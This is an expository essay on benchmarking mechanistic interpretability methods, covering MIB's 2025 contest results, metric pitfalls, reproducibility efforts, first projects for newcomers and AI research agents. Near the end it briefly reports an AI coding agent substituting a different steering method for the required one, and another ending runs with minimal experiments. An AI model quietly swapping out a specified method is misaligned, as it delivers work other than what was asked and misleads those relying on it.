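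Outside interest was even lower than these small numbers suggest. Yaniv Nikankin's circuit team included four of MIB's authors, two of whom also helped organise the contest. Philipp Mondorf's circuit team and Lea Hirlimann's causal variable team each had nine members, eight of whom were on both teams. Going by the names on the papers, only Nicolò Brunello's team had no overlap with MIB's authors or with another team. Such overlaps are common in a young field, but they mean that MIB had hardly begun to attract outside researchers.

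Mondorf's team combined existing methods, which is called ensembling. The parallel version averages each edge's importance scores from three kinds of attribution patching. The team also tried weighted averages, maximums and minimums, but the plain average worked best. The sequential version starts with the scores from EAP-IG-inputs, MIB's best baseline overall, then uses a slower method to learn which edges to prune. A hybrid averages the results of the three kinds of attribution patching and the sequential version.

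Nikankin's team kept the usual importance scores but changed how to pick edges from them. An edge could get a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, which left it unclear whether the edge helped or hurt. The team therefore recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. It also tried integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that chooses all the edges together instead of repeatedly taking the best remaining one.

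Brunello's team scored whole paths from input to output. Ablating one edge disturbs every path through it, whereas this method tries to remove the effect of a single path.

These are some of the scores. CPR rewards a circuit for performing the task well and CMD penalises it for differing from the model, so a high CPR and a low CMD are good:

| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, IOI in Qwen | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 | CPR, IOI in Qwen | CPR, colour questions in Qwen | Combinations covered |
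|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 11 of 11 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 3 of 11 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 3 of 11 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 3 of 11 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 9 of 11 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3 of 11 |

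The hybrid had the best or joint-best CPR in every setting where Mondorf's team tested it. Edge selection had a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs in seven of nine combinations, but on CMD it was better in three, tied in three and worse in three. The size of the CPR gains is uncertain because the baselines' figures appear to be the public ones.

Arad and colleagues are too generous when they write that all the entries did at least as well as the strongest baselines. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.57 on IOI in Qwen, compared with 0.72 for random edges. Edge selection had a CMD of 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. They are more careful in their overall conclusion that there is "no clear winner" because the best method depends on the measure.

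Another reason to avoid naming a winner is that the five entries in the table are missing 34 of the 55 possible scores on each measure. All three ensembles ran only on GPT-2 and Qwen, the two smallest models, so nobody knows whether the hybrid would have kept its lead on Gemma or Llama. The organisers suggest that teams may have run short of memory, time or graphics cards before the deadline. They didn't measure how much computation each method needs, but averaging four methods naturally takes more than running one.

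None of the five entries has a score on the InterpBench model, whose circuit is known. So although the contest produced better scores on MIB's two measures, it produced no evidence that the new methods find the right edges more often.

The causal variable track had a similar problem. Hirlimann's team extended DAS, which learns directions that hold a variable such as a city's continent. Both versions of the extension pass the features through a non-linear function, and the more flexible one adds a small neural network during training. In Llama, the simpler version raised average accuracy from 75 to 84% on questions about a city's continent, from 58 to 70% on its country and from 63 to 72% on its language. The gains were at most 4 points on the colour questions, and there was no gain on the carried 1 in addition.

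The organisers warn that a flexible enough method can locate almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025. The method may be learning to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. The failure on the carry is slightly reassuring, since a method that could produce any variable might have produced that one too, but the test included only the simpler version of the method. If a ranking is based on accuracy alone, competitors have a reason to make their methods more flexible, and scores could rise without anyone learning more about the model.

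### From competition to replication

MIB's leaderboard stayed open after the contest, and researchers have used the benchmark in their own papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January 2026, reports CMD only for Llama. Its numbers for rival methods come from the original MIB paper, and allowing such reuse is one of the main purposes of a shared benchmark. The paper's method, RelP, came first on three of five tasks and second on the other two.

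*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also uses MIB's public test sets to compare a new method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and task, CMD is 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr has the higher CPR, though mostly because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. The two measures thus rank the methods in opposite orders, and the gap is much wider than any in the contest. The paper also reports its own scores alongside MIB's.

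In 2026 the workshop turned to checking published results. Its organisers announced a Reproducibility Challenge, described by BlackboxNLP (2026), in which participants pick a paper and test it further. They can work on any of four themes:

- **Baselines:** Do the results hold up against better-tuned or more recent alternatives, including random and trivial ones?
- **Ablation:** Which parts of a method produce the gains? (Here the word means removing parts of the method, not of the network.)
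- **Generalisability:** Does the method work on other models, tasks or software?
- **Benchmarking and evaluation:** Does it still look good under other measures, or when people judge whether it is useful?

The organisers welcome negative results, and say they want to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity. One reason they give is the finding that common methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They also cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's paper on steering with SAEs as evidence that careful work can rescue a method. That paper's comparison with rival methods would be a good subject for the first theme.

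The workshop also has a special track for papers of up to six pages that repeat well-known results with proper controls. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) explains that such work helps the field but is usually hard to publish. Entries to the challenge closed at the end of July and the workshop is planned for late October, so it is too early to judge what the challenge has achieved.

The workshop's 2026 announcements mention no ranked contest. Seven of the eight people who wrote the report on the 2025 contest are organising the 2026 workshop, including Aaron Mueller, one of MIB's two lead authors. They may have changed their minds, but two years are too few to show a trend, and replication doesn't replace a ranking. Earlier retests of other people's defences made researchers want RobustBench.

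*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed another ranked contest, for the 2026 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It is named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for models that solve hard maths problems. Participants in the new contest get a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions.

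One problem gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. Mathematicians have written its solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. If the model fails on most of the changed versions, its original success counts as fragile. The score is the percentage of correct predictions, which is easier to interpret than CPR.

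On a sample of the data, a probe on the activations got 58% right and a classifier that uses the model's confidence got 69%, where guessing gets 50%. The private test set has 30 problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. At 70% accuracy, chance alone could move a score by roughly 6 points either way, and probably more because the cases share problems. A narrow win would therefore be weak evidence that one method is better. The organisers plan to publish confidence intervals and significance tests.

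The rules let participants use weights and activations, but also any statistic they can get without looking inside the model, so the winner may not have interpreted anything. Allowing external methods seems right if the aim is to find out whether interpretability helps, because they are the natural baseline.

Štefánik and colleagues expect 20 to 40 good submissions, while the latest contest for solving the maths problems attracted more than 4,000 teams. If fewer than three teams enter, they plan to run more baselines themselves. The main phase runs from 15 July to 25 October, according to the contest's website, AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026).

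### How the two fields compare

| | Adversarial robustness (RobustBench) | Interpretability (MIB) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A classifier that no allowed change can fool | Disputed |
| Measure | Robust accuracy | CPR and CMD, which can favour different methods |
| Entrants | 45 defended models at launch, 98 by April 2026 (main table) | Four teams with ten methods in the 2025 contest |
| Entry | A public paper and a trained model | Edge scores, or nine circuits per combination |
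| Hidden test set | None, but anyone can try a new attack | Yes |
| Needed for publication | A recommended minimum test | Not a condition in the workshop's 2026 calls |

RobustBench has more entrants than MIB partly because it is older. Its organisers could start with dozens of models from existing papers, and by 2021 its main table had grown by 18 to 63. Compared with that increase, ten methods in MIB's first year doesn't seem so few. However, RobustBench drew on a much larger field, so it had many more potential entrants.

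Entering is about equally easy in both cases because the organisers run the final test. The heavy computation comes earlier, in training a robust classifier or searching a large model for circuits. Štefánik and colleagues offer teams up to 10,000 hours on high-end graphics cards, which would remove this obstacle for those that receive them.

MIB is stricter than RobustBench about keeping test data hidden, but its private test set only checks whether a circuit also works on new sentences. It can't detect when the measure itself gives the worse circuit a higher score, which is the problem Geng and colleagues studied.

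In robustness research, one altered image can settle a dispute. The neighbouring field of neural network verification holds an annual competition for programs that try either to prove that a network satisfies a property, such as resisting every allowed change to its input, or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the organisers now require programs to submit any counterexample they find, so that others can check it when two programs disagree. In the longer term, the organisers also want proofs from programs that claim a property holds. No comparable evidence can show that a proposed circuit in GPT-2 is wrong, because researchers could still dispute the choice of ablation and prompts.

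There is no sign that interpretability papers need an MIB score to be accepted. The workshop's 2026 calls encourage random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other datasets, but don't prescribe a benchmark. Many researchers still use their own measures. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that each group's software has a particular kind of ablation built in, so numbers from different papers can't be compared.

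Interpretability already resembles a leaderboard culture in one way, though, because researchers keep working on the same few tasks. The CircuitKIT paper attributes this to the matching prompt pairs that circuit methods need, which are hard to make for a new task, so researchers reuse the old ones. Robustness researchers concentrated on CIFAR-10 in much the same way. MIB added two neglected tasks to prevent this, but in the 2025 contest two of the three circuit teams covered only three model-task combinations each, and two of each team's three were on IOI.

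### Disagreement about the goal

Mueller and colleagues propose MIB as a "stable standard". If its tasks and measures stay the same for years, researchers can tell whether a new method improves on an old one. This assumes that finding circuits and variables is worth doing well, whatever people later use them for.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer takes that for granted. After the team's disappointing results with SAEs, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in a late 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for it. They recommend trying simple methods first and using elaborate tools only where the simple ones do worse. Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field.

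Someone who holds this view doesn't object to scores, but would want rankings to cover every method that might do the job, including prompting. AxBench and AuditBench come closer to this than MIB does. A pragmatist should also be willing to drop a proxy task once it no longer represents the real problem, which makes a ranking that lasts for years less attractive.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. He expects such understanding to carry over to new situations better than a tool that merely works on today's tasks. He points to progress towards simpler circuits that still pass strict tests of faithfulness.

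A ranking could serve this goal too, by scoring circuits on size and admitting only those that meet a minimum level of faithfulness. MIB's ranking doesn't do this well, because it gives very small circuits so little credit. Any such ranking would also have the faults of faithfulness scores. Still, a lasting benchmark fits the ambitious position better than the pragmatic one, because complete understanding is a fixed goal.

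Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a short account of their parts. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with a concept such as honesty and studying how the whole model represents it. If they are right, a better circuit ranking would measure progress on the wrong problem.

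Top-down methods can compete on practical benchmarks, and their results on AxBench were mixed. Difference in means beat SAEs, but LAT, which Hendrycks helped develop, did not. These results don't settle whether complete understanding is possible, and neither side claims that a steering benchmark would.

### Five measures instead of one

Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge. One difficulty is that researchers describe circuits in different units. Some use attention heads, others use neurons or learned features, and each unit needs its own checks. Researchers also show favourable examples, leave out baselines and reward explanations that people find persuasive over those that match the model. The survey proposes evaluating a method in five ways:

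| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of ablation? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different seeds |
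| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Loss of performance without them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour |

The first dimension tests whether predictions based on a method's results are correct. If a method gives three heads scores of 3, 2 and 1, ablating the first should do the most damage and ablating the third the least. A stability test would have detected the edges whose signs kept changing in the 2025 contest. Completeness is a separate dimension because a method can pass both tests and still miss most of what the model does.

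Causal validity has three parts. Let $M$ be performance on the behaviour, $S$ the chosen components and $s(S,B)$ the effect of ablating $S$ on behaviour $B$. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M(\text{model without }S)}{M(\text{model})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M(S\text{ alone})}{M(\text{model})},$$

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}.$$

The sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose the logit difference on IOI is 4 for the whole model, 1 without the circuit and 3 for the circuit alone. Necessity and sufficiency are both 0.75. If ablating the circuit also lowers performance on two control tasks by 0.5 each, specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75.

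By these formulas, an empty circuit has a sufficiency of 0.25 if ablating every component leaves a logit difference of 1, whereas MIB's formula gives it 0. The survey recommends a comparison with random components of the same size, which would reveal the problem but not correct the score. Specificity also depends on the choice of controls. With four more control tasks that each lose 0.5, the same circuit would score 3/6, or 0.5. Two teams could therefore both follow the framework and report scores that aren't comparable.

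The last dimension returns to Doshi-Velez and Kim's demand for experiments with people. If volunteers predict the model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 70% with it, the explanation scores 10 points. Another measure is how often people manage to fix an error in the model. The survey acknowledges that such studies are slow, expensive and subjective, and that an explanation may help an interpretability researcher but mean nothing to a doctor. It names MIB, AxBench, RAVEL and SAEBench as benchmarks of causal validity, but none of them tests whether an explanation helps a person.

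The authors recommend running each method with several seeds and settings, comparing it with baselines and reporting results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones. They concede that the thresholds for success are arbitrary, that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies and that results will depend on the task. They offer the framework as a starting point for standardisation.

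The five results would be hard to turn into a leaderboard, because nobody has said how to weigh stability against completeness. SAEBench does not average its scores for the same reason. Reporting five results makes it harder to win by exploiting a single measure, but it also lets every team find one on which it comes first. The rule about reporting unfavourable results is therefore very important, and a workshop or journal would have to enforce it.

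## What do benchmarks change for a newcomer choosing a first project?

Before interpretability had shared benchmarks, a newcomer usually had to find a question, invent a test and persuade strangers that the test was fair. Benchmarks now supply most of this. Someone with an idea for finding circuits can download MIB's sentences and code, compare the idea with a table of baselines and upload the result. Feedback comes within hours or days, and people with no reputation benefit because strangers can read the score without having to trust the person who produced it.

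In an exploratory project, the newcomer picks a puzzling behaviour and tries to explain it. They practise making decisions that a benchmark's organisers have already made, such as which question is worth asking and what evidence would show that a hypothesis is wrong.

No study seems to have compared people who started one way with people who started the other, so claims about which route teaches more rest on argument, mentors' experience and a few career histories.

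### What beginners currently hear

In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to longer work in sprints of a week or two. He orders skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Beginners find out within hours whether their code works, but learning to prioritise experiments takes weeks and learning to have good ideas takes months. He therefore tells them to borrow their first questions, for example by extending a paper.

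A newcomer can also take a question from a benchmark, but none of his seven suggested starter projects involves entering a ranking. Three replicate and extend a paper, for instance by checking whether a direction that controls refusals in one model also exists in another. The other four are exploratory. One of these is to try as many tools as possible on the secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues, which at least have a known answer.

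The techniques he considers essential are activation patching, probing, using SAEs, and reading the texts that most activate a feature. Later in the guide, he sets strict standards for evaluation. He expects a steering vector to beat a change to the system prompt, and he wants researchers to tune the baselines as much as the new method. He also wants them to remove each part of a method to see whether it matters. His example is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by finding a meaningful direction, but follow-up work found that a random direction did just as well.

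Nanda puts practical tasks with baselines first on his list of promising new directions. He is much less keen on the kinds of work that SAEBench and MIB rank. He describes small refinements of SAEs as the tail end of a fad, though he makes an exception for designs that address a basic fault, such as Matryoshka SAEs. He also thinks that finding a circuit is no longer enough unless it reveals something more about the model. So some of the questions that are easiest to score are ones that an influential mentor considers overworked. This matters less for a first project, since he says beginners shouldn't worry about novelty while they are learning.

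His main recommendation for practice is ARENA, a course of coding exercises. In the sections he picks out, learners build a small transformer, read and patch activations, and use a pretrained SAE. These sections teach learners to use the tools but appear to include little on how to compare them on a benchmark.

MATS is a research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Its largest cohort so far has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and fellows do 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. How much a fellow learns about benchmarks depends on the mentor. Arthur Conmy's group evaluates interpretability techniques on safety problems, and its projects can include creating benchmarks and comparing methods with baselines, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Nanda's current group follows the pragmatic approach he argued for in late 2025.

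MATS gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste (judgement about which problems and experiments are worthwhile) and technical implementation, so admission requires more than the ability to raise a benchmark score.

Nanda's own selection process is more open-ended. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (August 2025), he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice. His ideal application teaches him something new by stating a hypothesis and presenting the evidence for and against it. About 32 people then enter a five-week exploration phase, and about eight continue, chosen largely on the basis of a two-week project. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) shows that his next call kept the exploration phase. A slightly better leaderboard score alone would probably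 not impress him, though a good explanation of why it rose might.

Five of the eight people in one of his cohorts had little experience with interpretability, and seven former participants now do interpretability research at leading AI companies. These outcomes are encouraging, but they don't show that exploratory work is better training, because he selects his scholars from a competitive pool of applicants.

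### Who built the measures

Besides competing on a benchmark or ignoring it, newcomers can build or check one. MATS's page on the SAEBench paper lists three of its 15 authors, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and David Chanin, as MATS fellows. Their coauthors include Nanda, Conmy and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorials. Chanin lists MATS as one of his affiliations on his 2026 audit of SAEBench.

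Some people have therefore entered the field through work on measurement, and one of them later published a critique of the result. But these are success stories, and nobody has counted the fellows whose benchmarks went unused. Not all fellows are beginners. Nanda mentions that Conmy and Joshua Engels, who later co-wrote the study of SAE probes, had already published several interpretability papers when they joined him. Fellows also had experienced supervisors, which someone working alone would lack.

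### Four possible first projects

The entries below are judgements based on how the published work went, since nobody has surveyed first projects.

| Project | Main skill | Computing | Likely output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a method to a ranking | Engineering and tuning | One graphics card for small models, far more for large ones | A score and working code | The gain is noise, or no gain appears |
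| Replicate a paper with stronger baselines | Careful experiments | Usually similar to the original | A confirmation or correction | The new set-up differs from the old one |
| Audit a metric | Statistics and experimental design | Low with public models, higher if new training is necessary | A warning, or evidence that the metric works | The fault doesn't affect any real decision |
| Study one behaviour in depth | Asking questions and testing hypotheses | Low for a small model | An explanation with evidence | A plausible story that nobody has tried hard to refute |

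Submitting a method to a ranked benchmark gives a newcomer the quickest feedback but the fewest kinds of useful result, since a method that loses may leave little to publish. Few teams entered MIB's 2025 contest, so a newcomer could rank highly, but that would be weak evidence that the method is good.

Replication suits a beginner better because a negative result is also useful, and BlackboxNLP's 2026 Reproducibility Challenge gave such work a venue. In their work on steering, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reran one method and copied the other methods' scores from the original paper. A newcomer should avoid this and rerun every method in the comparison, even if that means covering fewer models.

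An audit can take little compute, but it is easy to underestimate how much. Chanin turned off activation storage for his five reruns so that each was independent. On SAEBench's published timings, five complete runs for an SAE with 16,000 latents would take about a day on one graphics card if every run repeated the preparation. Training new SAEs can take much longer.

The in-depth study teaches the most about choosing questions but is the hardest to do well without a mentor. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on. He suggests trying another approach after two hours without learning anything, and recommends an hour's review at the end of even a small project. A beginner who does neither can easily spend weeks collecting examples that fit a favourite explanation. Publishing randomly chosen examples along with the best ones makes this cherry-picking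 easier to spot.

For most people without a mentor, a replication or a small audit seems the best start. Both come with a question and something to compare against, but the newcomer still has to decide what would count as a convincing answer. Someone who already has a strange behaviour in mind has a good reason to start with that instead. Nanda suggested to a reader who was unsure about entering the field that a weekend on a small project would teach them more about whether it suited them than a lot of reading.

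### An audit from question to result

CE-Bench, which scores SAEs on pairs of contrasting stories, would suit a small audit. It takes the largest response among thousands of latents, so an SAE that has learned nothing might score well by chance. Gulko and colleagues also left Matryoshka SAEs out of their comparison. The audit could measure how well a random SAE scores and check whether similar Matryoshka SAEs get distinguishable scores.

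The newcomer doesn't need to train anything for this, because Chanin has published his four Matryoshka variants, each trained with three seeds. Two variants are enough for a first attempt, such as the ones that use one and four nested sizes per training step.

Before running anything, the newcomer writes down what each outcome would mean. If random SAEs score as high as trained ones, CE-Bench isn't detecting what training adds. If one variant's scores differ between seeds as much as the two variants differ from each other, these results aren't enough to rank the variants on CE-Bench.

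**Building the random baseline.** CE-Bench uses only the latents' activations, so only the encoder matters. The newcomer creates 20 encoders with random weights and the same number of latents as the trained SAEs, then sets a threshold for each one so that its L0 matches theirs. CE-Bench penalises SAEs with more active latents, so an unmatched baseline could lose for that reason alone. Random encoders need no training, so making 20 takes very little computing.

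**Score everything the same way.** Suppose the 20 random SAEs score between 0.58 and 0.66, with an average of 0.62, and the trained ones score as follows (all these numbers are invented):

| Variant | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nested size | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Four nested sizes | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

On CE-Bench, every trained SAE beats all 20 random ones, which gives each a p-value of 1/(20 + 1), or just under 0.05, so the benchmark does detect training. But a random SAE gets about three quarters of the trained score, so a score of 0.62 for a new SAE should be compared with the random baseline and not taken as a sign of partial success.

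**Compare the variants.** With only the first seed, four nested sizes would win by 0.03. With only the second, they would lose by 0.06. Over three seeds the average difference is 0.01. Its standard error comes from the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, 0.026 and 0.036:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.026^2}{3}+\frac{0.036^2}{3}} \approx 0.026 .$$

With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from roughly −0.06 to 0.08. The variants could be equally good, or either could be better by more than the observed difference.

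A CE-Bench score can depend on which stories the benchmark uses. To estimate this uncertainty, a newcomer can draw 1,000 subjects at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, then recalculate the score and repeat the process many times. The five story pairs about each subject should stay together because they aren't independent. Changing a seed in the test won't reveal this uncertainty, since CE-Bench gives the same score whenever it runs on the same stories.

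The newcomer should try to refute the result by reading some of the story pairs with the highest scores and some chosen at random. If the latents mostly respond to a difference in length or style, CE-Bench has a problem that the random baseline didn't reveal. The newcomer should be even more suspicious of an exciting result. If the random SAEs had scored 0.80, a bug in the code that rescales the latents would be a more likely explanation than a worthless benchmark until the newcomer had ruled it out.

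The write-up would report all 26 scores and the predictions, including any that failed. It could conclude only that CE-Bench distinguishes trained from random SAEs on this model and doesn't separate these two variants with three seeds each. That result is modest, but it could help other researchers interpret CE-Bench scores.

### AI agents that run the experiments

An AI agent could carry out much of that audit, and there are good reasons to expect that beginners' work with clear scores will be automated first. An agent can try many versions of a method and keep whichever scores best, but nobody can automatically score the choice of a good question. The available measurements don't test this prediction directly, though.

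*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) presents a system of AI agents that propose hypotheses about a model, run experiments, check the results and revise their work. The agents can draw on a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 methods. The team compared the system with Claude Code (a general coding agent) and AI Scientist (an earlier system for automated research).

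For the main test, the team chose 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only the claim to test, without the paper or its code, and designed and ran its own experiments. Three human experts and two language models then graded the use of data, the design, the execution and the analysis. Under human grading, Mechanist scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four criteria. The paper reports that it led Claude Code by about 9–13% and AI Scientist by 31–38%. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims a system confirmed.

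The human experts put Mechanist first on all nine topics. When language models graded, it led on only five and the gaps were smaller, possibly because the experts noticed subtler errors. Its lowest reported score was 67.4%, on safety, still above Claude Code's 48.2%.

The errors resemble those of inexperienced researchers. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts, so many of its runs ended with a minimal experiment. In one experiment, Claude Code replaced the required steering method with a different one and used a fixed steering strength without searching systematically for a good value. Mechanist used the required method and chose the strength using separate data.

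This is good evidence that agents can do a large part of a replication when given the claim, but weaker evidence about the rest of research. The same team built Mechanist and selected the papers, and no beginners attempted the 16 claims for comparison. The test also didn't include improving a leaderboard score or auditing a metric, so it can't show which kind of first project agents will take over first.

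Mechanist's own hypotheses also got the best grades for novelty, impact and testability, but a language model did the grading, and a high grade doesn't show that an experiment would support the hypothesis. The paper includes four case studies in which the system carried its ideas through to results. In one, it found attention heads in a small language model that matter for reporting what another person believes. Removing the most important head cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%, while removing random heads changed little. Because these are successful cases, they don't show how often the system fails. Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people continue to set the research goals and the criteria for success.

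Other evidence comes from people's accounts of their work. The interpretability company Goodfire writes in *You and Your Research Agent* that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. According to a summary on the forum page *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital with more capacity?*, automation is raising the standard for human contributions. Neither account measures how much beginner work has disappeared.

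Nanda already strongly recommends that his applicants use language models for coding and writing, since he wants to see how well they do research with the tools they would normally have. They are still responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output. In his guide, he also advises people to rewrite the code for their key experiments by hand if an AI wrote most of it, in case it contains errors they missed.
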